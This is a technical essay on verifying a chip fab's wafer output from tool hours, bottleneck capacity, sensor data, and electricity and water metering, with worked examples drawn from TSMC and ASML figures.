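Robinson's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* describes four definitions of availability, which differ in whether engineering time counts as available and whether non-scheduled time belongs in the total. For these scanners, the four definitions give values from 87.6% to 91.8%. Inspectors would do better to ask for the hours and calculate availability themselves.

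A bigger difficulty is that the operator assigns the states. Robinson describes tools in "soft idle", which a fab books as non-scheduled although they need only a few qualification tests to run again. A fab may bring one back for a few days while another tool is in maintenance. An operator could also run saleable wafers during hours booked as engineering. Even the productive hours may come from the production system. The software that FabTime (2010) describes marks a tool as productive when the system records a lot (a batch of wafers that travel together) entering it, and as standby when the last lot leaves. Inspectors who distrust those records need their own evidence of when each tool was working, and should count every hour in which wafers went through it, however the operator labeled that hour.

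### From hours to wafers

Suppose a group has n tools, and each could have worked for H hours. If r is the most wafers that one tool can process per hour, and L is the fewest passes that a finished wafer needs in that group, then the number of wafers N is limited by

N ≤ n × H × r / L.

As with exposures, inspectors have to allow for unfinished wafers at the start and end of the period.

For the 25 scanners, n × H is 18,000 hours. Suppose the fab really makes 50,000 wafers a month and each needs 67 DUV passes, which is 81 minus the 14 EUV passes assumed earlier. Suppose also that the scanners average 250 wafers an hour while working. Inspectors don't know that average, so they must use 330, the highest published speed for an immersion scanner. This illustrative table shows how the ceiling falls as they learn more.

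| What inspectors have established | Hours | Wafers per hour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scanners | 18,000 | 330 | 88,700 |
| Hours in working order | 16,200 | 330 | 79,800 |
| Productive hours | 13,400 | 330 | 66,000 |
| Productive hours, and a top speed of 275 | 13,400 | 275 | 55,000 |

Metering productive hours cuts the slack from 38,700 wafers to 16,000. If inspectors also had to include the 440 engineering hours, the ceiling would rise from 66,000 to about 68,200. Nearly all the remaining slack comes from speed, because inspectors have to allow for 330 wafers an hour when the scanners averaged 250. If they had a count of passes, they would not need the speed, and the ceiling would be 50,000.

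Fabs combine these losses into a single figure, OEE, which stands for "overall equipment efficiency" in SEMI's E79 standard, though many fabs say "effectiveness". OEE is the product of four fractions: availability, the share of available time spent processing, actual speed divided by ideal speed, and the share of wafers that are good. For these scanners, ignoring scrap and repeated work, it is 0.900 × 0.827 × 0.758 × 1, or about 0.564.

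Overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) equals good output divided by what the tools could have made running nonstop at their ideal speed. The inverse of OEE is therefore the ratio of a ceiling based only on tool counts to real output. Here that ratio is about 1.77, with a ceiling of 88,700 and real output of 50,000.

FabTime (2001) put typical overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) in a wafer fab below 50%, so a ceiling based on tool numbers would be more than double the real output. That figure is old, and it includes tools that a fab has no reason to keep busy. Even at an OEE of 75%, the ceiling would be 33% too high. Inspectors could use such figures to judge how much metering might help, but an operator's own OEE is not evidence of output, because the operator calculates it from the wafer count in dispute.

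They should also be wary of assuming that some idle time is unavoidable. According to FabTime's 2010 newsletter, many fabs plan to run a tool for no more than 85% of the time it is available to manufacturing. Wafers arrive unevenly, and without spare time to catch up, queues keep growing. In the simplest queueing model, with one machine and random arrivals, the average wait is u / (1 − u) times the processing time, where u is utilization. At 85% the wait is 5.7 processing times, and at 95% it is 19. Waits would be much shorter for a group of 25 interchangeable scanners, but would still grow steeply as utilization approached 100%.

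An operator with a reason to cheat might accept the longer waits. Raising utilization from 85% to 95% would increase output by 12%, or about 5,900 wafers a month in this fab, so a ceiling that assumed 85% would be too low. The longer waits would be visible, though, because more unfinished wafers would pile up in front of the tools.

### When the assumed speed is wrong

If a tool is faster than inspectors think, real output can exceed their ceiling. ASML (2026) told investors in April that an upgrade available immediately could raise the speed of every NXE:3800E, its main EUV scanner, from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. With the five EUV scanners assumed earlier, inspectors who missed the upgrade would set the monthly ceiling nearly 2,600 wafers too low.

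They might be unable to tell that anything had changed. ASML (2026) said in July that much of its upgrade business is now "software led" and takes little machine time. Its service and upgrade sales that quarter were €300 million above its forecast, mainly because customers wanted more output from machines they already had.

Other tools can get faster too. The US toolmaker Applied Materials describes a customer that planned to remove some tools without starting fewer wafers. Engineers simulated different robot settings, robot speeds and process times to find ways to get more wafers per hour from the remaining tools. An inspector who counted the tools before and after would have expected output to fall.

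Timing a tool during a visit doesn't reliably give its maximum rate either, because it may not be running at its fastest. According to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*, the EXE:5200B High-NA scanner reached 135 wafers an hour in acceptance tests. ASML's annual report gives 175 for the same model. The conditions probably differed, but an output ceiling calculated from the acceptance tests would be 23% lower than one calculated from the annual report.

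A tool's speed can also depend on the order in which lots arrive. In FabTime's 2011 newsletter, an engineer at the chipmaker TowerJazz explains that some deposition tools must empty completely before they change recipe, so they process more wafers per hour when consecutive lots use the same recipe. Because an operator could group lots this way to raise output without modifying the machine, r has to be the speed for an unbroken run of one recipe.

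Inspectors also need to distinguish the time a wafer spends in a tool from the interval between finished wafers. A machine that coats wafers with resist might hold 40 at once for 15 minutes each, and so finish 160 an hour. Dividing its working hours by 15 minutes per wafer would give only four an hour, which would set the ceiling on output far too low. Furnaces that heat many wafers together can lead to an overestimate instead. A furnace with room for 100 wafers runs for the same time with 50, so inspectors who know only its hours have to assume that every load was full, and their ceiling may be too high.

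### The tool group with the least spare capacity

Every finished wafer has to go through all the tool groups in its recipe, so the group that can handle the fewest wafers an hour limits the whole fab. Agrawal, Xenos and Shah (2023), in *Global virtual factory simulation for energy efficiency*, use a small model fab in which two stations have two machines each and a third has one. Each wafer visits every station twice. If each visit took an hour, the stations with two machines could each handle one wafer an hour, but the single machine could handle only one every two hours. Adding machines at the other stations would not increase the fab's output.

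A full-size fab has many more groups. One standard research dataset that Agrawal and colleagues list, from the industry consortium SEMATECH, has 275 machines in 103 groups and a recipe of 364 steps. The next table covers six groups in the fab with a declared output of 50,000 wafers a month. The EUV and DUV speeds are published, but the other figures are invented.

| Tool group | Tools | Wafers per hour | Passes per wafer | Monthly ceiling |
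|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | 5 | 230 | 14 | 59,100 |
| Etching | 130 | 80 | 110 | 68,100 |
| Polishing | 40 | 60 | 25 | 69,100 |
| Deposition | 150 | 60 | 90 | 72,000 |
| DUV scanners | 25 | 330 | 67 | 88,700 |
| Implantation | 25 | 200 | 40 | 90,000 |

The EUV scanners set the limit on the fab's output. This is plausible because a fab has the strongest reason to keep its most expensive machines busy.

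The other ceilings matter if the operator has hidden an EUV scanner. A hidden sixth scanner would raise the scanners' ceiling to 71,000, but the etching tools would still limit output to 68,100. To use the extra scanner fully, the operator would also need six more etching tools and two more polishers, all running at the top speeds in the table. Inspectors who missed the scanner but counted the etching tools and polishers correctly would still have a valid ceiling on output.

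These further ceilings depend on less certain values of L. Inspectors can count lithography passes from the masks, but a fab can sometimes combine two etching or deposition steps in a single visit to a tool, which would lower L and raise the ceiling. Many of these tools also have several process chambers around one robot. If one chamber of four is off, the tool may keep running at about three-quarters of its normal speed, and a meter that records only whether the tool is working would not show the slowdown. Inspectors should therefore count hours for each chamber. E10 already has rules for such tools.

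Once inspectors meter productive hours, the lowest ceiling can come from a group other than the one with the least spare capacity. The calculation no longer includes idle time, so the tightness of a group's ceiling depends on how well inspectors know its top speed and passes per wafer. In this example, the DUV scanners have one of the loosest ceilings when inspectors only count tools. If inspectors metered the DUV scanners' hours and established that these scanners could not exceed 275 wafers an hour, their ceiling would be 55,000, lower than the 59,100 for the EUV scanners.

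The bottleneck group may be the best tools to meter first, because they run steadily and fabs tend to study them closely. INFICON's *FabTime Newsletter* (2024) recommends checking overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) daily only for bottleneck tools and tools doing much worse than expected.

### Ratios between tool groups

Each lithography pass requires other tools to coat, develop, etch and clean the wafer. If scanners make more passes, the counts on these tools should rise too.

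Suppose the operator runs 55,000 wafers but rigs the scanner counters to show the 4.05 million passes that 50,000 wafers would need. The coating machines would record 4.455 million passes, or 1.10 per recorded exposure instead of 1.00. With 110 etching passes per wafer, the ratio of etching passes to recorded exposures would rise from 1.36 to 1.49. Inspectors could see that something was wrong without knowing how many wafers the fab had made. The same check would work if the operator printed some layers on an undeclared scanner and used declared tools for the rest.

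Coating is a more reliable check than etching, because the ratio of coating passes to exposures should stay at one even when the fab repeats a lithography step. If engineers find a badly printed pattern before etching, they can strip the resist and print the pattern again. This adds a coating pass and an exposure but no etching pass, so the ratio of etching passes to exposures falls slightly.

Changes in the recipe can move the ratios much further. ASML said on its April call with investors that one High-NA exposure can replace three or four on a standard EUV scanner, and that the number of process steps for some critical layers can fall to a tenth. A fab that switched even a few layers would have new ratios between exposures, etching and deposition. Inspectors would need separate ratios for each product and process, and the number of wafers made with each. If ordinary changes in the product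 mix moved a ratio by 2% a month, an operator could hide about 1,000 wafers out of 50,000 within that variation.

A ratio check also fails if the operator lowers every count by the same proportion. That might be feasible if only scanners and coating machines had meters. If every tool group had meters, the operator of a fab like the one in the SEMATECH dataset would have to falsify the counts for around a hundred groups and keep them consistent as tools broke down and products changed.

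### Sensors for movement and machine state

Much of the equipment can already report what it is doing. Kontron AIS's *SEMI E116* describes a standard under which tools report whether their chambers, robots and load ports (where wafer boxes dock) are idle, busy or blocked. Robot and load port activity is close to what inspectors want, since each wafer has to go in and out of the tool. But these reports come from software on the operator's equipment, so inspectors would probably want at least some sensors of their own.

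A motion sensor on the robot that loads wafers could count passes directly. A sensor on the power cable could show when a tool was working if the tool drew noticeably more current then than when idle. Vibration sensors would probably work best on scanners and polishers, because the largest moving parts in those tools move mainly when a wafer is present. An etching tool's vacuum pumps also run between wafers, so their vibration would reveal less about when the tool was working.

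Etching tools and many deposition tools have a measure comparable to laser pulses, the RF-hour. These tools use radio-frequency (RF) power to turn gas into plasma, and an RF-hour is one hour with that power on. Sun, in *Standard for Definition and Measurement of Equipment Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM)*, reports that SEMI's 2021 update of E10 added measures based on work done, with RF-hours and laser pulse counts as examples. These measures are meant for tracking reliability, but inspectors could use them too. Suppose that a wafer needs at least 110 minutes of plasma over its whole etching recipe and that a fab's etching tools logged 100,000 RF-hours in a month. The fab could then have fully etched at most about 54,500 wafers that month. If the tools also used plasma to clean their own chambers, the limit would still hold, but actual output would be further below it.

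Sensors can detect that a machine was moving or drawing power, but not which E10 state the operator gave it. The OPC Foundation, which sets standards for communication between machines, gives an example in *C.3 Example interpretation for SEMI E10*. A machine that is not running counts as standby if the operator has set it to processing mode, and as engineering if the operator has set it to setup mode. A current sensor would give the same reading for both. Inspectors can ignore this distinction if they count all hours in which the machine processed wafers.

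A sensor for working hours doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose it detects 90% of the hours in which the 25 scanners are processing wafers and wrongly counts 10% of the other hours as processing. From 13,400 real processing hours it would record 12,520. To get a safe upper limit, inspectors would divide by 0.9 and use 13,911 hours, raising the ceiling from 66,000 to about 68,500. With 98% accuracy the ceiling would be about 66,500. Both errors are smaller than the uncertainty over whether the scanners' top speed is 275 or 330.

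Counting passes needs a better sensor, but inspectors no longer have to know how fast the tools run. If a robot sensor caught 99% of the 3.35 million DUV passes, and inspectors could prove only that it caught at least 97%, they would calculate a ceiling of about 51,000 wafers. The 97% minimum has to hold even if the operator tries to defeat the sensor. A 3% error in ordinary use could become much larger if the operator learned which robot movements the sensor missed and loaded the undeclared wafers that way.

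## Electricity use of the fab and of single tools

Every tool needs power to process wafers, and the power company already meters the electricity that enters a fab. Inspectors could therefore start from those meter readings, but it is difficult to separate the electricity used to process wafers from the fab's base load.

### The load model

Inspectors can apply the earlier formula for base load and marginal consumption to wafer passes. If B is the base load in kilowatts (kW), T the length of the period in hours, e the marginal consumption per pass in kilowatt-hours (kWh), and P the number of passes, then total consumption E is

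E = B × T + e × P.

Solved for output, this becomes

P = (E − B × T) / e,

and dividing P by the number of passes per wafer gives the number of wafers. An implanter and a cleaning tool use different amounts per pass, so for a whole fab it is easier to count layers and let e stand for all the processing that goes with one mask.

If the base load is 60% of consumption and inspectors know it only to within 5 percentage points of the total, the wafers' share is 40%, give or take 5 points. The inferred output is therefore uncertain by 5/40, or an eighth. The same 5-point uncertainty causes a larger percentage error in output when the base load is a larger share of consumption, as this illustrative table shows.

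| Base load as share of total | Error in output if base load is off by 1 point | If it is off by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| 60% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 5% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% |

A meter error has the same effect. With a 60% base load, a total that is 1% too high makes the inferred output 2.5% too high. Producing 1% more wafers adds only 0.4% to the fab's consumption, which a few hot days could easily hide.

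An error in e affects the output estimate without this magnification, but it combines with the error in the base load. If the base load could be as low as 55% of consumption and e could be 10% below its best estimate, the ceiling on output is 45/40 ÷ 0.9, or 1.25 times the best estimate. A fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month would have a ceiling of 62,500.

### Supporting systems and the supply meter

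Much of a fab's electricity goes to systems other than production tools. According to Agrawal and colleagues, a cleanroom needs about a hundred air changes an hour. Fans must move that air and chillers must cool it whether or not wafers are moving. The *Worldwide Fab Energy Survey Report* (1999), from the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), covered 14 fabs in six countries. Production tools used a little over 40% of the electricity, chillers about 25% and recirculating air about 11%. The rest went to systems such as exhaust, compressed air, nitrogen and ultrapure water.

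TrendForce's *TSMC's EUV Program Cuts Peak Power 44%* (2025) puts tools at 46.1% of TSMC's electricity use and supporting systems at 53.9%. TrendForce took the figures from the news site TechNews, which credited Tom's Hardware. The energy chapter of TSMC's *2024 Sustainability Report* gives the total, about 25,550 gigawatt-hours (GWh) for 2024, but not that split. The 46.1% figure is still believable because it is close to EPRI's earlier result.

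The base load can be higher or lower than the 53.9%. Tools use power while they wait for wafers, which raises it, but some supporting systems use more power when more wafers pass through, which lowers it. If supporting systems used the same power at any production level, and idle tools used half their normal power, the base load would be about 77% of the total. A 5-point error would then change the inferred output by 22%.

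Weather makes the base load harder to estimate. If a hot month raised the chillers' consumption by 10%, and chillers used a quarter of the fab's electricity, as in EPRI's fabs, the fab's total consumption would rise by 2.5%. If the base load were 60% of the total, inspectors who ignored the weather would overestimate wafer output by about 6%.

The supply meter is difficult to bypass, because an operator would need another source of power on the site, and those are small at present. According to TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report*, the company generated about 25 GWh for its own use in 2025, less than 0.1% of the roughly 28,770 GWh it consumed. It also burned natural gas equal to 7.1% of its total energy use, though not for production. Inspectors would want to meter the gas as well, because an operator could switch some heating from electricity to gas and use the electricity saved to make wafers.

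### A test on TSMC's yearly figures

TSMC publishes its electricity use per wafer layer, so we can test how well one year's ratio predicts the next year's output. The company counts layers on 300 mm wafers and converts smaller wafers to 300 mm equivalents. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from its two reports, and the other three are calculated from those figures.

| Year | Electricity (GWh) | kWh per layer | Layers (millions) | Layers predicted from previous year's ratio | Error |
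|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16,060 | 26.7 | 601 | | |
| 2021 | 18,080 | 25.9 | 698 | 677 | −3% |
| 2022 | 21,080 | 27.7 | 761 | 814 | +7% |
| 2023 | 23,220 | 40.5 | 573 | 838 | +46% |
| 2024 | 25,550 | 37.1 | 689 | 631 | −8% |
| 2025 | 28,770 | 34.7 | 829 | 775 | −6% |

Dividing TSMC's electricity-related emissions by its emissions per layer gives nearly the same layer counts, for example 572 million in 2023. This confirms the arithmetic but is not independent evidence of output, because all the figures come from TSMC.

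In 2023 electricity use rose by 10% while the number of layers fell by a quarter. An inspector who applied the 2022 ratio to 2023 electricity use would have overestimated TSMC's output by 265 million layers. An overestimate is harmless when the figure is used as a ceiling. The errors in 2024 and 2025 are smaller but more serious, because output was higher than the previous year's ratio implied, so ceilings based on those predictions would have been too low.

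Weak demand explains part of the 2023 jump in electricity use per layer. TSMC attributes that year's larger carbon footprint for wafers from its older processes to lower-than-expected use of its capacity and a change in which raw materials it counted. But even if all electricity use in 2022 had been base load, spreading it over a quarter fewer layers would have raised the ratio by only 33%. The ratio rose by 46%, so the rest must come from new load. Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2023 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of TSMC's earnings call, gives the start-up of the 3 nm process and lower utilization as main reasons for that year's fall in profit margin. A new production line uses power for air, cooling and tool testing well before it makes many wafers.

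The load model doesn't fit these years either, for the same reason. Between 2022 and 2023, each additional layer would have had to use minus 11 kWh. The figure for 2023 to 2024 is more plausible, at about 20 kWh per additional layer, compared with an average of 37 kWh per layer. If each additional layer really used 20 kWh, base load would have been about 46% of total electricity use in 2024. The real base load was probably higher, because some of the added electricity must have powered new buildings and tools.

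These are company-wide averages over many fabs and processes, so a single fab with a fixed set of tools should have a steadier ratio. That ratio can still change quickly while a process is new. Measured in layers per kilowatt-hour, TSMC's 3 nm process was 1.5 times as efficient in its second year of volume production as in its first, and its 5 nm process was 1.6 times as efficient in its fifth year as in its first. If inspectors had measured a 3 nm line in its first year and used the result throughout the second, the operator could have made 50% more wafers than they calculated from the same electricity.

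### Coefficients borrowed from other fabs

When inspectors cannot calibrate a fab, the main obstacle to using figures from similar fabs is how much fabs differ. *Analysis of Energy Consumption in Fabs* (Pillai, 2011) compares electricity use per square centimetre of silicon per mask layer, a measure that adjusts for wafer size and product complexity. It uses 27 observations from industry surveys made in 1997, 2007 and 2011. By this measure, the least efficient fab used more than five times as much electricity as the most efficient, and the standard deviation was 45% of the mean.

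To set a ceiling on a fab's output, inspectors have to assume that it could be as efficient as the best fab in the survey. For the least efficient fab, the ceiling would then be more than five times its real output.

Some of the spread comes from scale. Pillai found that electricity per unit fell by about 26% with each doubling of output, and that output alone accounted for 76% of the variation (on logarithmic scales). At that rate, doubling output would raise total consumption by only about 47%. In the load model, a 1% rise in output raises consumption by 1% multiplied by the wafers' share of the total. In Pillai's regression, consumption rises by 0.555%, which is what the load model would give if the base load were 44.5% of the total.

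That number is not very reliable, however, because the larger fabs also had newer equipment. When Pillai added the size of the chips' smallest features to the regression, as a stand-in for newer technology, the estimated effect of scale shrank by a third and was significant only at the 10% level. A rough 95% range from this second regression includes base loads from zero to about 60% of consumption. Both regressions also compare different fabs, while inspectors need to know how one fab's electricity use changes when it makes more wafers.

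Average electricity use has also changed a lot over time. According to Pillai, electricity per unit in 2011 was about a third of its 1997 level. Use by tools had halved, while use by everything else had fallen to a quarter. EPRI's average of 0.393 kWh per square inch per layer works out at about 43 kWh for one layer on a 300 mm wafer. A third of that is about 14 kWh, well below any figure TSMC has reported since 2020. The surveys and TSMC may count layers differently, but electricity use per layer has probably risen again as processes have become more demanding. Inspectors could not safely assume that the long decline had either continued or stopped.

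EPRI warns against drawing sweeping conclusions about the industry's efficiency from its data, because the fabs mostly measured and reported their own consumption without an audit, and some were still starting up.

### Meters on single tools

A meter on one tool excludes the chillers and fans, so a much larger share of its reading may depend on how many wafers the tool processes. EPRI's pilot studies suggest that metering individual tools is practical. Engineers could measure running tools without disrupting production, and about 20% of the tools used 80% of the electricity that went to tools. Inspectors might therefore measure most of that electricity by metering a fifth of the tools.

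The pilot studies also found that tools used far less electricity than their manufacturers' design figures. Inspectors who divided a tool's consumption by its rated power would therefore underestimate its working hours and set too low a ceiling on output.

EUV scanners use more power than any other tool in a fab. TechInsights' *EUV Lithography*, a summary of a report by that consultancy, puts each scanner's use at up to 10.2 GWh a year and their combined share at about 11% of total electricity. *Shining brighter* (van Gerven, 2025) repeats the 10.2 GWh figure, rounds the share to 10%, and gives up to 12.2 GWh for High-NA models.

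Flaherty, in *Power is next challenge for EUV lithography*, gives another figure, 1,400 kW per tool. It probably refers to High-NA machines, which Flaherty discusses just before it. A machine drawing 1,400 kW all year would use 12.3 GWh, very close to van Gerven's High-NA figure, whereas 10.2 GWh a year corresponds to an average of about 1,160 kW. Flaherty also says EUV tools alone will use 54,000 gigawatts a year by 2030, but TechInsights gives that number for leading-edge fabs as a whole, in gigawatt-hours.

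An EUV scanner that draws 1,160 kW and processes 220 wafers an hour uses about 5.3 kWh per wafer pass. An inspector can't work out the number of passes by dividing the scanner's consumption by 5.3 kWh, because the scanner may also draw power while it waits. If it draws nearly as much waiting as it does working, its monthly electricity use will be nearly the same whether it processed 150,000 wafers or none, and the inspector would learn almost nothing more from the meter than from counting scanners.

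The important quantity is the gap between idle power and processing power, but few published figures show it. Agrawal and colleagues observe that companies are open about their buildings' energy use but often withhold production details to protect their methods, and that many plants lack the sensors to collect such data.

How a tool works suggests how its power use will vary with output. An etching tool switches on its radio-frequency power only when it needs plasma, so its consumption should rise visibly for each wafer. A vacuum pump runs continuously, and its load changes only somewhat with gas flow. A furnace has to stay hot between batches, but it probably draws extra power when a cold load goes in, which would let inspectors count batches but not the wafers in each.

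TSMC's scrubbers provide an indirect measurement of how much power idle equipment draws. Scrubbers clean the gases that leave the production tools, and the electrically heated ones have to stand by at 700 to 1,000°C. Each has a backup, which TSMC used to keep hot even while it was treating no gas. TSMC now keeps the backups in sleep mode until the main unit shows a fault. This saved 85 GWh across 2,444 units, an average of about 4 kW per unit over a year.

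### When idle tools use less power

The best evidence on EUV scanners comes from TSMC's programme to reduce their energy use. TSMC (2025) reports that it cut the scanners' instantaneous power by 44%, and that a pilot in one fab saved about 8% of a scanner's yearly consumption. The company linked the power controls to its factory automation system and to production demand. It began installing them in three fabs in September 2025 and planned to cover all its EUV scanners by the end of the year.

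TSMC does not explain how a 44% cut in power becomes an 8% saving in energy. Tom's Hardware, cited by TrendForce, suggests that a scanner might switch to a low-power mode when no wafers are waiting. If so, and if the scanner previously drew about the same power all the time, the 44% cut would apply for 8/44, or 18%, of the hours. That is a plausible share of time for such an expensive machine to spend waiting.

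On these assumptions, the programme would make a scanner's electricity use far more informative about its working hours. Take an illustrative scanner that draws 1,160 kW while processing and works for 590 of the 720 hours in a month. Before the change, it would use 835 megawatt-hours (MWh) however many hours it worked. Afterwards, it would draw 650 kW when idle and use 769 MWh. If it worked 100 hours less, it would use 718 MWh, so inspectors could distinguish the two months using only the monthly total.

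They could calculate the working hours as

hours = (E − idle power × T) / (processing power − idle power).

A 2% error in the assumed processing power would change the estimate by about 5%. If idle power were 95% of processing power, the same error could change the estimate by 30% or more.

A meter that recorded power every minute would be even better, because inspectors could count the minutes in which this scanner drew more than, say, 900 kW without knowing either power level exactly. That count would give them the scanner's working hours, which they need to calculate an upper limit on its passes.

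The operator could spoil this measurement by turning off the low-power mode. Every hour would then look like a working hour, and the ceiling would go back up to the scanner's nonstop output. That ceiling would still be valid, and inspectors would notice that the idle periods had vanished. An improvement that lowered processing power would be more dangerous. AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* reports that TSMC had already cut the power consumption of its EUV scanners by 24% through undisclosed techniques. Another cut of that size would bring the illustrative scanner down to about 880 kW while processing, and a meter with a 900 kW threshold would then count no working hours.

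The electricity EUV scanners use per wafer is also falling for other reasons. TSMC says better scheduling reduced it by about 30%, and AnandTech reports a target of 1.5 times better energy efficiency per wafer by 2030. It is unclear how much these savings overlap. The 8% saving may be more than most scanners achieve. TSMC expects the programme to save 190 GWh in total by 2030, or 38 GWh a year over five years. That equals an 8% saving on only about 47 scanners using 10.2 GWh a year each, and TSMC very likely has more.

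TSMC is considering similar controls for DUV scanners and for equipment outside lithography, and in 2025 it began studying energy-saving modes that would cut tools' standby electricity use. If these succeed, meter readings from many tools will show more clearly when wafers are present, but inspectors would have to recalibrate the meters after each change.

### Savings that could hide wafers

An operator that saves electricity without telling inspectors could use it to process undeclared wafers without raising the reading at the supply meter. TSMC carried out 2,141 energy-saving measures in 2025, which save about 900 GWh a year, or roughly 3% of its electricity. A fab with a 60% base load that secretly saved 3% could process 7.5% more wafers on the same electricity, which is 3,750 more a month if it declares 50,000. If it added the wafers gradually as the savings came in, the meter reading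 would not jump.

A fab can save energy without new equipment by changing its schedule. Agrawal and colleagues compared ways of scheduling the same work in their small model fab, and the best schedule used 26.7% less energy than the worst case under a first-come, first-served rule. An operator who ran a wasteful schedule during a witnessed calibration run and an efficient one afterwards could in principle make 36% more wafers with the same machine energy. The gain in a real fab would be much smaller, because the model leaves out air conditioning and other supporting systems and the comparison uses the worst case. It would still be sensible for inspectors to calibrate over several weeks of ordinary production and to repeat the calibration without warning.

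Meters inside the fab would help expose such savings. If inspectors metered the chillers, fans and pumps separately, they could see the base load fall instead of assuming it had stayed the same. They could also check whether the separate readings added up to the supply meter's total, since any gap could be electricity going to an undeclared tool.

Inspectors are more likely to spot a hidden tool if it draws a lot of power. At TSMC's 2025 average of 34.7 kWh per layer, a fab making 50,000 wafers a month with 81 layers each would draw about 195 megawatts. One hidden EUV scanner would add 0.6% to that. Inspectors would detect it only if the combined error of all the meters were below 0.6%, and a hidden etching tool would be much harder to detect. But the operator would need many etching tools to make a significant number of extra wafers, and inspectors might detect their combined load.

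Climate campaigners are asking for some of the figures that inspectors would want. *TCAN Welcomes TSMC's More Ambitious Net-Zero Pathway* (Chao, 2026), written for the Taiwan Climate Action Network, calls on TSMC to give Taiwan's energy regulator and power company its capacity and electricity use per unit of production for each process. *TSMC's renewable energy gap is putting Taiwan's AI chip advantage at risk*, also by Chao, calls for indicators of energy per wafer pass. The data are meant for forecasting electricity demand and holding TSMC to its efficiency targets, but inspectors could also use them to replace the company-wide average electricity use per unit of production with a figure for the process that makes AI chips. An operator planning to cheat would want to overstate that figure, because inspectors would then infer fewer wafers from the same electricity use. Inspectors would therefore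 need to check it against production they had watched themselves.

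## Water, gases and process chemicals

Consumption of materials that go mainly onto wafers should track a fab's output more closely than electricity use does. Coating machines dispense photoresist mainly onto wafers, for example, so an idle fab needs very little of it but still needs most of its air conditioning. Other materials, such as the water in exhaust scrubbers, flow at much the same rate however many wafers the fab processes. Inspectors would therefore gain more from choosing the right material to measure than from buying a better meter.

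### What each wafer pass uses

Several kinds of fab tools use a set dose of material for each wafer, then stop until the next one arrives. A coating machine squirts a small pool of photoresist onto the wafer, then spins the wafer to spread it into a thin film. After exposure, another module pours developer over the wafer. A polishing machine feeds slurry, a liquid containing fine abrasive, while pressing the wafer against a pad. Etching and deposition tools let in gas for as long as the recipe specifies.

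Gas flow is usually expressed in standard cubic centimetres per minute. The mass of gas used equals the flow multiplied by the time and the gas's molar mass, divided by 22,400, the number of cubic centimetres that one mole of gas fills under standard conditions. An etching step with a carbon tetrafluoride (CF4, 88 grams per mole) flow of 100 standard cubic centimetres per minute would use about 0.4 grams in one minute.

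Deposition tools also use gas when no wafer is inside. Films build up on the chamber walls, and the tool removes them by running a cleaning gas such as nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) between wafers. *ForgetMeNot* (Basu Roy, Kanakagiri and colleagues, 2025), a model of fluorinated emissions from chipmaking, lists chamber cleaning at many stages of production and gives it as the only use of fluorinated gases in ion implantation. The amount of cleaning gas a fab uses depends on how many wafers a tool processes between cleans. Doubling that number would halve the cleaning gas used for the same output.

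The table ranks materials from best to worst by how well they indicate wafer passes. The ranking is a judgement based on how the tools work. Chipmakers rarely publish their doses, so all the amounts except the one for tap water are illustrative assumptions.

| Material | Amount | What else affects the total |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 2 ml per lithography pass | Flushing of pipes, expired bottles |
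| Developer | 60 ml per lithography pass | Flow settings, recovery from waste |
| Polishing slurry | 250 ml per polishing pass | Flushing, pad preparation |
| Etching gas (CF4) | 0.4 g per etching pass | Frequent recipe changes |
| Cleaning gas (NF3) | 6 g per chamber clean | Number of wafers between cleans |
| Rinse water, measured at the tools | 370 litres per layer | Flow through idle tools |
| Tap water, measured at the supply | 153 litres per layer (TSMC, 2025) | Recycling, weather, new buildings |
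| Purge nitrogen, scrubber water | No fixed amount per pass | Number of tools switched on |

Purge nitrogen is in the last row because pipes and chambers need it to keep out air and moisture even when they are empty. A nitrogen meter would show roughly how many tools were switched on.

### Water from the supply to the drain

City water goes to a purification plant, which removes particles, dissolved salts and organic matter until the water is "ultrapure". Tools use most of the ultrapure water to rinse wafers. Used water leaves through separate drains according to what is in it. TSMC has 39 such drainage systems. It treats the cleaner streams and reuses them, in some cases for cooling towers and scrubbers, and sends what it cannot recover to a wastewater plant. The fab also draws water to wash the air entering the cleanroom, and it collects rain and condensation from its air conditioning.

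Recycling weakens the link between the supply meter and the wafers. Let u be the water that tools use per wafer, N the number of wafers, r the share of tool water that the fab recycles, and F the fresh water that everything else needs. The supply meter then reads

S = F + (1 − r) × u × N.

Suppose a fab makes 50,000 wafers a month, its tools use 30 cubic metres of water per wafer, and it recycles 88% of that. The tools then use 1.5 million cubic metres a month, of which only 180,000 must be fresh. If cooling towers, scrubbers and other systems need another 420,000, the supply meter reads 600,000. The figures are illustrative, but the proportions are close to those of TSMC, which recycled 319 million cubic metres in 2025 and took in 127 million cubic metres of tap water. TSMC's average recycling rate for process water stayed between 85% and just over 90% from 2021 to 2025.

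The next table shows what happens if the operator secretly runs 5,000 extra wafers and then improves the recycling rate by one percentage point.

| Situation | Tool meters (m³) | Supply meter (m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 wafers, 88% recycled | 1,500,000 | 600,000 |
| 55,000 wafers, 88% recycled | 1,650,000 | 618,000 |
| 55,000 wafers, 89% recycled | 1,650,000 | 601,500 |

The extra wafers raise the tool reading by 10% and the supply reading by only 3%. Slightly better recycling brings the supply reading almost back to its original level. The recycling rate does not affect the tool reading, because the tool meters measure the water before recycling.

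Fabs routinely make improvements of this kind. In 2025 TSMC achieved new water savings of 6.73 million cubic metres, about 5% of its tap water. More than 90% came from recycling more wastewater and improving its recycling systems, which need not change how much water reaches a wafer. A 5% saving in the example fab would free 30,000 cubic metres of fresh water a month, enough for about 8,300 undeclared wafers.

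Many tools keep a little ultrapure water flowing while idle so that bacteria don't grow in the pipes. A monthly total from a meter on one of these tools would include both this idle flow and the water used for rinsing, but readings every few seconds could be used to separate them. A bigger obstacle is the number of meters needed. The trade news site t.media describes a drainage project at one TSMC fab that involved about 1,000 machines and 5,887 drain points. Inspectors would probably do better to meter the pipes that supply groups of cleaning and polishing tools.

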